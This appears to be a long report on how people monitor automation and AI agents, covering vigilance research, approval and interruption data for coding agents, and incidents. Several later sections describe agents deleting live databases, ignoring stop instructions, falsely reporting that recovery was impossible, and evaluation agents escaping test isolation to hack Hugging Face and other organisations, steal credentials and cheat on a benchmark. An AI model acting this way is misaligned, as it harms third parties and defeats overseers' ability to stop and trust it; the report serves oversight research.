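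In Mackworth's experiments, published in 1948, participants watched a pointer move round a blank white face, one step a second, and had to report when it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes. Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, calls the early fall drastic. Later experiments found that this decline, known as the *vigilance decrement*, is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

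On some tasks, people's performance declines little over time. In one series of experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 signal sources for several hours and their performance hardly fell, although they missed many signals throughout.

### Failing to see a signal or hesitating to report it

A tired watcher may get worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or may start to want stronger evidence before reporting one. *Signal detection theory* separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as misses. It assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence, which is higher on average for real signals. Sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of the evidence:

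d′ = (average for signals − average for ordinary events) / standard deviation.

The *criterion* is how much evidence the watcher needs before reporting. In the hypothetical example below, the evidence follows a bell curve, and the criterion is measured in standard deviations above the average for ordinary events.

| Watcher | d′ | Criterion | Signals reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
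| Fresh | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| More cautious | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Less sensitive | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

Both changes reduce detection to 50 percent, but they need different remedies. A supervisor can ask the cautious watcher to report doubtful cases, though this will cause more false halts. The less sensitive watcher needs a rest or a clearer display.

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about which change causes the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the dispute. Some early researchers thought that people mainly become more cautious about reporting when events come slowly, and lose more sensitivity when events come fast. Recent work has challenged the evidence for lost sensitivity, partly because many experiments produced very few false alarms. Alternatively, people may stop paying attention for a while, which reduces both correct reports and false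 alarms. In terms of the stopping-time test, greater caution delays the decision, while poor sensitivity or inattention delays noticing.

### Bainbridge's argument and the complacency experiments

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of automation* (1983), which Nash cites, that automation leaves people with the task they do worst, watching for rare failures. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues note in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) that operators also get less of the experience they need to take over.

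*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss automation failures. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes one such experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults using a computer flight simulator tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a gauge drifted off centre. The software usually corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the correct key.

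The software's reliability stayed constant for half the participants. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 of 16 for the rest. For the other half, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes, so both halves had the same number of faults left to catch on average.

After the fourth block, people with the alternating software were catching more than 80 percent of its misses. Detection stayed low among people with constant software, with no significant difference between those whose software was good and those whose software was poor. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group's detection improved but remained below the alternating group's.

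Parasuraman and colleagues told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. They also warned everyone that the software was not fully reliable. Both groups received the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the difference between them. Across the two experiments in the 1993 paper, which had 40 participants, people detected failures very efficiently when the gauges were their only task. This supports the view that complacency comes from divided attention.

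The 1992 report also includes a small test of Bainbridge's point about lost practice. When people took a task back after ten minutes of automation, they performed no worse. But ten minutes is far too short to lose a skill, so the result is weak evidence about an operator who has not worked by hand for a year.

### Misses rise as targets become rarer

Airport screeners and radiologists miss targets, especially rare ones, even though they examine still images and decide for themselves when to move on. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50 to 1 percent in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent. Untrained people in other experiments have missed at least 40 percent of targets that appeared in 10 percent of images or fewer, according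 to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Professional training does not remove this *rare-target effect*, which both radiologists and airport security officers have shown in tests. The targets they look for at work are also rarer than those in most experiments. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

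People may miss rare targets because they stop searching too soon, demand too much evidence, or look in the wrong places. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for two target letters among similar ones. Each target appeared in 10 percent of images. Under ordinary conditions, the students missed 32 percent of the targets. In about 18 percent of cases they never looked at the target, and in the other 14 percent they looked straight at it but did not report it, much like the Volvo drivers who were looking at the obstacle when they hit it.

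*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases its conclusion on an experiment with 60 people. The claim is strong, but it fits the eye-tracking result, since someone who is daydreaming can look at an object without taking it in.

### Checking a coding agent's work

People using AI agents are in a similar position, except that the fault may be in finished work that looks correct. Dissanayake and colleagues measured how often people catch such faults. Thirty-six people aged 19 to 35, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

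Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 hidden defects that had usable results. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Most participants did some checking of their own, but they often checked the wrong thing.

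| What participants did | Hidden defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

In five cases people had the evidence in front of them and misread it. They also misjudged their own success, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. Even the seven advanced programmers fixed only 57 percent of the defects, compared with 17 percent for the six beginners. Success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the overall average of 39 percent could easily have been much higher or lower with different defects.

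Participants could take as long as they liked before handing over the code, so the experiment did not test their speed. They spent longer on the defects they caught (10.8 minutes on average) than on those they missed (5.8 minutes).

A better display may not help people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they were shown the usual long list of the agent's steps. The researchers then built a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

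*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, and should supervise it while it works. That would give them more chances to step in before harm is done. But live supervision of an agent that is usually right closely resembles Mackworth's clock task, so it would need ways to keep people attentive.

### Planting failures on purpose

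One remedy is to make failures seem less rare. Many countries require this at airports, where a system called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of guns and explosives into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted a fake. The system also records how many fakes each screener was shown and how many they detected, whereas most records lack the total needed to calculate a detection rate.

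Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In the experiment with eye tracking, planted targets raised students' detection of real targets from 68.0 to 75.6 percent without a significant change in false alarms. The students looked sooner at shapes resembling the most often planted target, but they did not search more of each image.

That explains the method's main weakness, which is that people get better at spotting only the kinds of fault that are planted. In another experiment, with 160 students looking for two different letters, people got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. A company that plants familiar faults therefore can't expect its staff to get better at spotting new kinds.

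The evidence on false halts is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues used bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which improved detection but also raised false alarms. Their participants searched for guns and knives, which may be more ambiguous than printed letters. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

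Planting failures also takes a lot of extra work when real ones are very rare. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted targets outnumbered real ones by two to one. If one check in 10,000 involves a real failure, raising the apparent failure rate to even 10 percent would take about 1,100 planted failures for each real one.

### Breaks, warnings and reasons

Breaks are among the best-supported remedies for declining detection. Mackworth's participants recovered fully when they rested for half an hour after the first half hour. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the decline in detection and the slowing of reactions. People in that experiment tended to make fewer false reports when they were most alert, so breaks probably do not cause extra false halts. However, resting for half an hour in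 every hour means that each post needs two people.

Rotating staff applies the same idea as giving breaks, but the experiments on breaks did not test handovers. The person taking over is rested but has not seen the earlier readings, and may need time to learn what is normal.

Telling people to concentrate helps much less. Mackworth warned some participants to be on high alert and expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but the warning made no difference. A telephone message encouraging other participants to try harder sharply improved their detection, but waiting for the call had made them worse overall. Klein and Feltmate count the call as an interruption, which may be why it worked when the warning did not.

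Feedback on mistakes looks more useful. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Practice may explain part of the increase. The rates cover only faulty code, so they do not show whether people wasted more time on correct code.

A visible failure may also make people more attentive, though not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The group that saw a correct task in between had only six people, so the difference could shrink in a larger experiment.

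Another approach is to prompt people to reason about a problem before or while they receive the AI's help, which reduced overreliance in experiments cited by Dissanayake and colleagues. But people who reject more of a system's advice may also reject more good advice, so the benefit depends on how often the advice is wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' own study, people were nearly as confident about defects they missed as about those they fixed, but they rated their checking as more thorough when they caught the defect. So asking "Which requirement did you test, and how?" would probably reveal more than asking "Are you sure?"

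Becker and colleagues also review several other attempts to help people find rare targets.

| What researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before answering | Rare-target effect remained |
| Showing people which areas they had not looked at | No more thorough search, no improvement |
| Filming people as they searched | Better detection overall, but rare targets still suffered |
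| Having two people search | Helped in some experiments but not in others |
| Asking for the most suspicious item in every image | Effect disappeared, but every image without a target produced a false alarm |

When researchers let people follow that last step with a decision on whether the suspicious item was really a target, the rare-target effect returned.

### Failure rates in the laboratory and in service

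The people in these experiments met failures far more often than most operators do.

| Experiment | How often failures occurred |
|---|---|
| Mackworth | 36 an hour |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | 12 to 42 an hour left for the person to catch |
| Becker and colleagues, ordinary conditions | 10 to 20 percent of images |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Two-thirds of tasks, half of them hidden |

People miss more targets as targets become rarer, and faults are more frequent in these experiments than in real use, so the experiments probably overstate how well people monitor machines. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also matter with software that was at least 99 percent reliable, but even their most reliable software missed a fault every five minutes on average.

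Low stakes may bias the results the other way. Becker's students took part for course credit, and one of the programmers said the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem worth as much effort. Professionals may try harder when lives are at risk, but the wartime radar observers did, and their detection still declined. The sessions were also short (two hours or less in Mackworth's case), so they cannot show how attention changes over months of watching a machine that almost never fails. Mackworth's participants saw 36 failures in an hour, and an experiment with a machine that failed once a year would have to run for 36 years to include as many.

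## People supervising AI coding agents

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, programmers checked an agent's code after the agent had finished it. Developers at work can also step in earlier, in two main ways. Some approve each action before the agent takes it, and others let the agent run and interrupt it if something looks wrong.

When a developer approves each action, the agent proposes a command, such as deleting a folder, and waits for an answer. This removes the time pressure but requires many decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Claude Code can read files without permission, but under its original settings users had to approve every command and file change.

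A developer who lets the agent run makes far fewer decisions, but has to notice and interrupt bad actions while the agent keeps working.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people use each method. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read users' sessions, so they had Claude classify the content and combined the results with usage data. They counted interruptions by turn. A turn starts when Claude Code begins work on a request and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

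| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code ran with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. Newcomers approve each action and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. They are also unusually heavy users. Automatic approval passed 40 percent at 750 sessions. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached that point must have averaged about five sessions a day. Some of the difference may come from who keeps using the product that heavily, rather than from what people learn.

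Anthropic also takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, including 12 at Microsoft, their own employer. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time. They assigned small tasks and checked the finished code, and some took an unusually long run as a hint that something was wrong. One found that further prompting could not get an agent back on course, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

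The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, so people often have little time to watch. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn, and few people are likely to watch a screen closely for that long.

### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code can also pause to ask its user a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. In 35 percent of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval or confirmation before acting.

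*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 percent of turns, while it stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent. It is unclear why the two studies disagree. The developers in *SWE-chat* were early adopters working on public projects, and most of their sessions took place after Anthropic's study, so the two groups may have worked differently. Anthropic has far more data, but outsiders can't inspect it.

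An agent's questions to its user are a weak safeguard when the agent is confident but mistaken. An agent that is wrong about which database it is working on has no reason to ask, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping to ask at the right moments.

### What an interruption shows

Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. These were the most common reasons.

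| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user had changed the requirements | 5% |

Only the first two reasons suggest that the agent did anything wrong, and even a correction may just supply a detail the user forgot to mention. Many interruptions therefore had nothing to do with misbehaviour. Some may have been false halts. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common patterns was a user stopping the agent before it had produced anything useful.

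Counts of interruptions, like other logs of interventions, leave out missed stops. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 turns need a stop. One group of users interrupts 90 turns, 30 of which needed it, and another interrupts 50, all of which needed it. The first group interrupts more often, but its stop rate is 30 percent and the second group's is 50 percent. A rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns could therefore accompany better or worse supervision.

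Baumann and colleagues have some evidence of faults that nobody caught. They ran a security scanner on the code that developers saved to their projects. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written at least 99 percent of the code, 0.15 where people and agents had written it together, and 0.12 where people had written all of it. Yet users objected to the agent's work in roughly 46 percent of their prompts in all three cases. People were evidently correcting their agents often, but mostly not for this kind of fault. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the agents caused the extra vulnerabilities.

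The objections came after the agent had finished a turn and were about ten times as common as interruptions. For most code this is early enough, because a developer can discard a bad change before anyone uses it. When Anthropic classified nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, it likewise found that only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. For those roughly 8,000 actions, a correction afterwards comes too late.

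### What the 93 percent approval rate leaves open

Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company connects this with "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A 93 percent approval rate alone cannot show whether developers are stopping dangerous commands. If nearly all prompts are safe, good supervision should produce a high approval rate. Suppose two developers each see 1,000 prompts, of which ten are dangerous. One is careful and refuses all ten, along with 60 harmless commands that look doubtful or unnecessary. The other refuses 70 harmless commands out of impatience and approves all ten dangerous ones, which gives both developers the same 93 percent approval rate.

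Anthropic's August 2026 update, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. They rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they are willing to say no. But users may disagree with a plan about how to do the work, while most permission prompts concern routine commands, so the difference is only weak evidence that users approve prompts carelessly.

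The same update describes a much better test, because the researchers planted the failure. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 refused it, a stop rate of 13.6 percent, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

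Time pressure cannot explain the result, since each prompt stayed open until the tester answered. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The drop resembles the decline in Mackworth's clock test, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

Developers at work could well stop harmful commands more often than the testers did. The testers used an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and a developer has more reason to read a command that would erase a company's database. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the result to justify having software review the agent's actions instead of people. It reported that the software blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Willison (2026), a software developer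 who writes about AI, accepted that constant requests for approval won't lead to safe behaviour, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4 percent of those under automated review. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the results from the planted command.

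Before automated review became the default for new sessions on most paid plans on 14 August 2026, many developers had already stopped approving each action. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point turned off the approval prompts or let Claude Code run shell commands without approval. Shell commands can do almost anything on a computer.

### Three agents that deleted data

A supervisor's lapse can lead to a serious loss within seconds if the agent deletes something. In three incidents outside the AI laboratories, people had very different chances of stopping the agent.

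In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit erased a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using it to build an application. By his account, he had told the agent to make no further changes, but nothing in the software enforced that instruction. Lemkin discovered the loss afterwards, so he could have prevented it only by seeing the command and refusing it before it ran. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Dhanorkar and colleagues list the Replit case among irreversible errors, but in Lemkin's account it was reversible, and he could have lost the data if he had believed the agent.

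In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, saw an AI agent deleting emails from her main inbox and struggled to stop it. She was using OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to sort her email, and had told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox before she connected it to her main one. Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction when it compressed its record of the conversation to save space.

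She noticed the deletions and told the agent to stop several times, but it did not stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Fortune reports that she ran to the computer where the agent was working. She stopped it by ending the program there.

Yue's delay came from carrying out the stop, whereas Knight's staff lost most of their time deciding and Citigroup's lost most of theirs noticing. An agent may ignore a message asking it to stop, as it may ignore any other instruction, and Yue had nothing like a factory's emergency stop within reach. Yue did stop the agent, but too late for some of the emails. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200, while AI Incident Database says only that it attempted to delete emails. Many email services keep deleted messages for some weeks,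 so recovery may have been possible unless the agent erased them permanently.

The fastest case came in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said a coding agent had deleted the company's live database in about nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test version of the system, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

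MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. An alert developer might read a command and press a key within nine seconds, but interrupting the agent after it had sent the request would probably have achieved nothing. A person could realistically have stopped the deletion only by refusing the command before the agent sent it.

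Recovery looked unlikely at first because the backups were gone too, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that months of customer data had been wiped out. Crane and Railway later said the data had been restored, but the disruption lasted more than 30 hours and left some rental businesses barely able to operate. Keeping deleted databases for a day before erasing them would help a host's customers far more than a faster way to interrupt the agent.

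### Scientists reviewing an agent's analysis

When scientists use agents to analyse data, mistakes can be harder to notice than a deleted database because the result may still look plausible. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes how one computational biology laboratory dealt with such mistakes, based on fieldwork there between October and December 2025. It quotes two scientists under the pseudonyms Ryo and Rachel but doesn't say how many people took part, so it can show how errors escape notice but not how often they do.

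The laboratory's team tests how well agents such as Claude Code perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the range that the automatic check accepted. The team found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

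An indexing error can be even harder to see. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. An agent that passes data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame, so each describes the wrong moment of a fly's movement. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks reasonable. Ryo's first check on this kind of analysis was to plot the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. This quickly exposes a badly wrong analysis but can miss a one-frame shift.

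The scientists reviewed the agents' results and logs afterwards rather than watching continuously. Reviewing them can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is of little use unless people can tell what the agent has done and when to press the button. Passi also co-wrote the developer interview study, so the two studies are not fully independent. But the argument fits the planted-command test, in which people could refuse but rarely did.

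People usually have plenty of time to stop an agent that makes an error in a scientific analysis, because the error does little harm until somebody publishes the result or builds on it. This team also had an unusual incentive to look, since its job was to find agents' mistakes. A scientist who only wants the answer and sees a tidy file of believable numbers has much less reason to spend half an hour reading how the agent produced them.

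## How OpenAI and Anthropic noticed and stopped their agents in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each learned that agents in their own tests had broken into other organisations' computers. They found out between nine days and several months after the break-ins.

Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack. They had turned off some of the public versions' safeguards, which would have interfered with the measurement, and had meant to keep the tests cut off from the internet. Nobody approved the agents' actions one by one, so people could stop the agents only if someone noticed the activity and interrupted it.

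### Three warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to try to cheat on the test. By then OpenAI's staff had received three warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report on the incident.

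In late May a team at the company saw agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI does not report any stop in response.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning on the company's research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but the run was a hacking test, so behaviour that would alarm staff elsewhere may have looked normal. Still, OpenAI could have repeated the test later, so stopping it needlessly would have wasted little more than time and computing power.

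Late on 4 July the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal software service. After an alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

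According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the outage did not know that agents had been communicating with one another without permission. Staff had seen signs of this in May and again in June. Without that information, the leaders could reasonably treat the outage as a security fault in one service, repair it and carry on.

| Warning | What OpenAI did | What failed | Time left before the break-in | Time until staff began stopping the runs |
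|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May, unauthorised internet access | No stop reported | Passing on the warning | About 6 weeks | 7 to 8 weeks |
| 27 June, alert traced to ExploitGym | Let the run continue | Deciding to stop | 14 days | 22 days |
| 5 July, alert after the outage | Repaired the service, resumed tests on 7 July | Grasping what the warning meant | Over 5 days | 14 days |

All three warnings left far more time to react than a driver or pilot gets. But a stop in May or June would have prevented the break-in only if OpenAI had kept the tests off until they were secure. The July repair shows how hard it was to judge whether they were secure, since the agents got around it within a day of the restart. Waymo made a similar mistake when it let its cars back on freeways too soon.

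### How Hugging Face cut the agents off

OpenAI reports no alert between the restart and 19 July, so for more than 11 days its staff did not notice that agents were on the internet. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Hugging Face itself had to stop the attack. According to OpenAI's record, the agents first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's machines at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts their last action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. That was about 58 hours after the first extraction. METR's reading of the agents' transcripts supports the date of the cut-off.

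It is less clear when Hugging Face noticed. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Since Hugging Face cut the agents off that Monday, it presumably detected them the same day or just before. noze reports that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but that the company neither raised their severity nor connected them in time. Software that uses a language model to sort such signals eventually linked them and revealed the attack.

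The weekend probably slowed the response. About two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed happened on the Saturday and Sunday. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

The cut-off limited the harm but came too late to prevent it. OpenAI found that in under 13 hours the agents had gone from running commands on a single machine to having administrator access in several of Hugging Face's computer clusters. The agents also copied private code and data, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

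Part of the attack may also have ended without anyone deciding to stop it. METR found that many of the agents' runs broke off early on 12 July, more than a day before the last recorded action, and does not know why.

OpenAI still did not suspect its own agents. After reading Hugging Face's disclosure, it contacted the company on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. By then Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement.

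### Five and a half hours on 19 July

An attack on its own systems finally led OpenAI to act. On Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in the research network, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

| Time (UTC) | Since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | 0:00 | Monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | 2:40 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
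| 15:59 | 3:56 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | 4:45 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | 5:31 | Agents solve a challenge that the test had set |
| 17:37 | 5:34 | Staff begin stopping the active runs |

The alert therefore came early enough to prevent much of that day's damage, but the stop came too late. The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool.

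OpenAI does not say when someone first read the alert or when staff decided to stop the runs, so people outside the company cannot tell how much of the delay passed before anyone noticed the alert and how much passed while staff were deciding. The alert went off just after 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, but the on-call staff may have been elsewhere.

OpenAI has since required responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule had applied on 19 July and the page had gone out immediately, the pause would have come at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

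The rule will sometimes halt a test unnecessarily, which is acceptable when staff can restart it. The rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, because staff found out what had caused that alert and still saw no need to stop.

### Ten days to shut down every copy

After the runs were stopped, responders still had to remove what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six workloads the agents had started and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running at all that day.

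Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, four days after the alert, staff had reported that all work using the family of research models involved was shut down, and the company had locked away the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But OpenAI also says it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier date. Staff then found another version from the same family, which was handling little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

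OpenAI does not report that this last version did any harm. But for up to six days the company may have believed it had stopped every copy when one was still running. A factory worker can see whether an emergency stop has worked, but to stop an AI model completely, staff need to know everywhere it is running, and OpenAI's list was evidently incomplete. The company is now developing tools to find and halt test runs by type of work, agent or task.

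OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it improved security. This was a larger stop, made under much less time pressure. On 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day after finding signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems, as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. It sent notices to the affected organisations on 27 July.

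The review covered 141,006 test runs. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents. Reading transcripts at random would have been an impractical way to find cases this rare, so Anthropic used an AI agent to search for them.

That search missed a set of transcripts. In August, staff gathering material for METR came across them and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them, selected by an initial scan, and found no other incidents as serious as the four.

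| Model | What it did | What ended the activity | Delay before Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | No human stop | 6 to 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took data from a company and deleted records | No human stop | At most about 16 weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package and used stolen credentials | Automatic removal of the package after about an hour | At most about 16 weeks |
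| Internal research model | Broke into a company's online application | The model stopped its own attack | At most about 16 weeks |

Anthropic didn't date each incident in its first report, but said the earliest was from April. The longest delay among those three was therefore between about 12 and 16 weeks, and the others may have been shorter.

Anthropic's main failure was that it noticed the problem too late. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody checking every few hours could have interrupted it, though perhaps not before the first harm. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Irregular, the partner that built the tests, had also missed it, as had the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July.

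PyPI, the public registry where programmers publish Python software, responded fastest. Its security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials leaked from that system to get into the company's database.

Anthropic had told the models they were working in a simulation, so a model could stop itself only if it recognised that its targets were real. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model identified the target as a real company in its written reasoning but carried on.

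The internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded in its reasoning that the target was real. This was encouraging but may have been luck, because when Anthropic later reran the model from different points in the transcript, it continued attacking in most of the reruns.

In the fourth incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 could not abort its task and then broke into other organisations' systems. Designers who want a model to give up safely have to give it a way to do so.

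### What newer monitors would have caught

Both companies later tested monitoring software on records of their incidents. Some of these monitors examine a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

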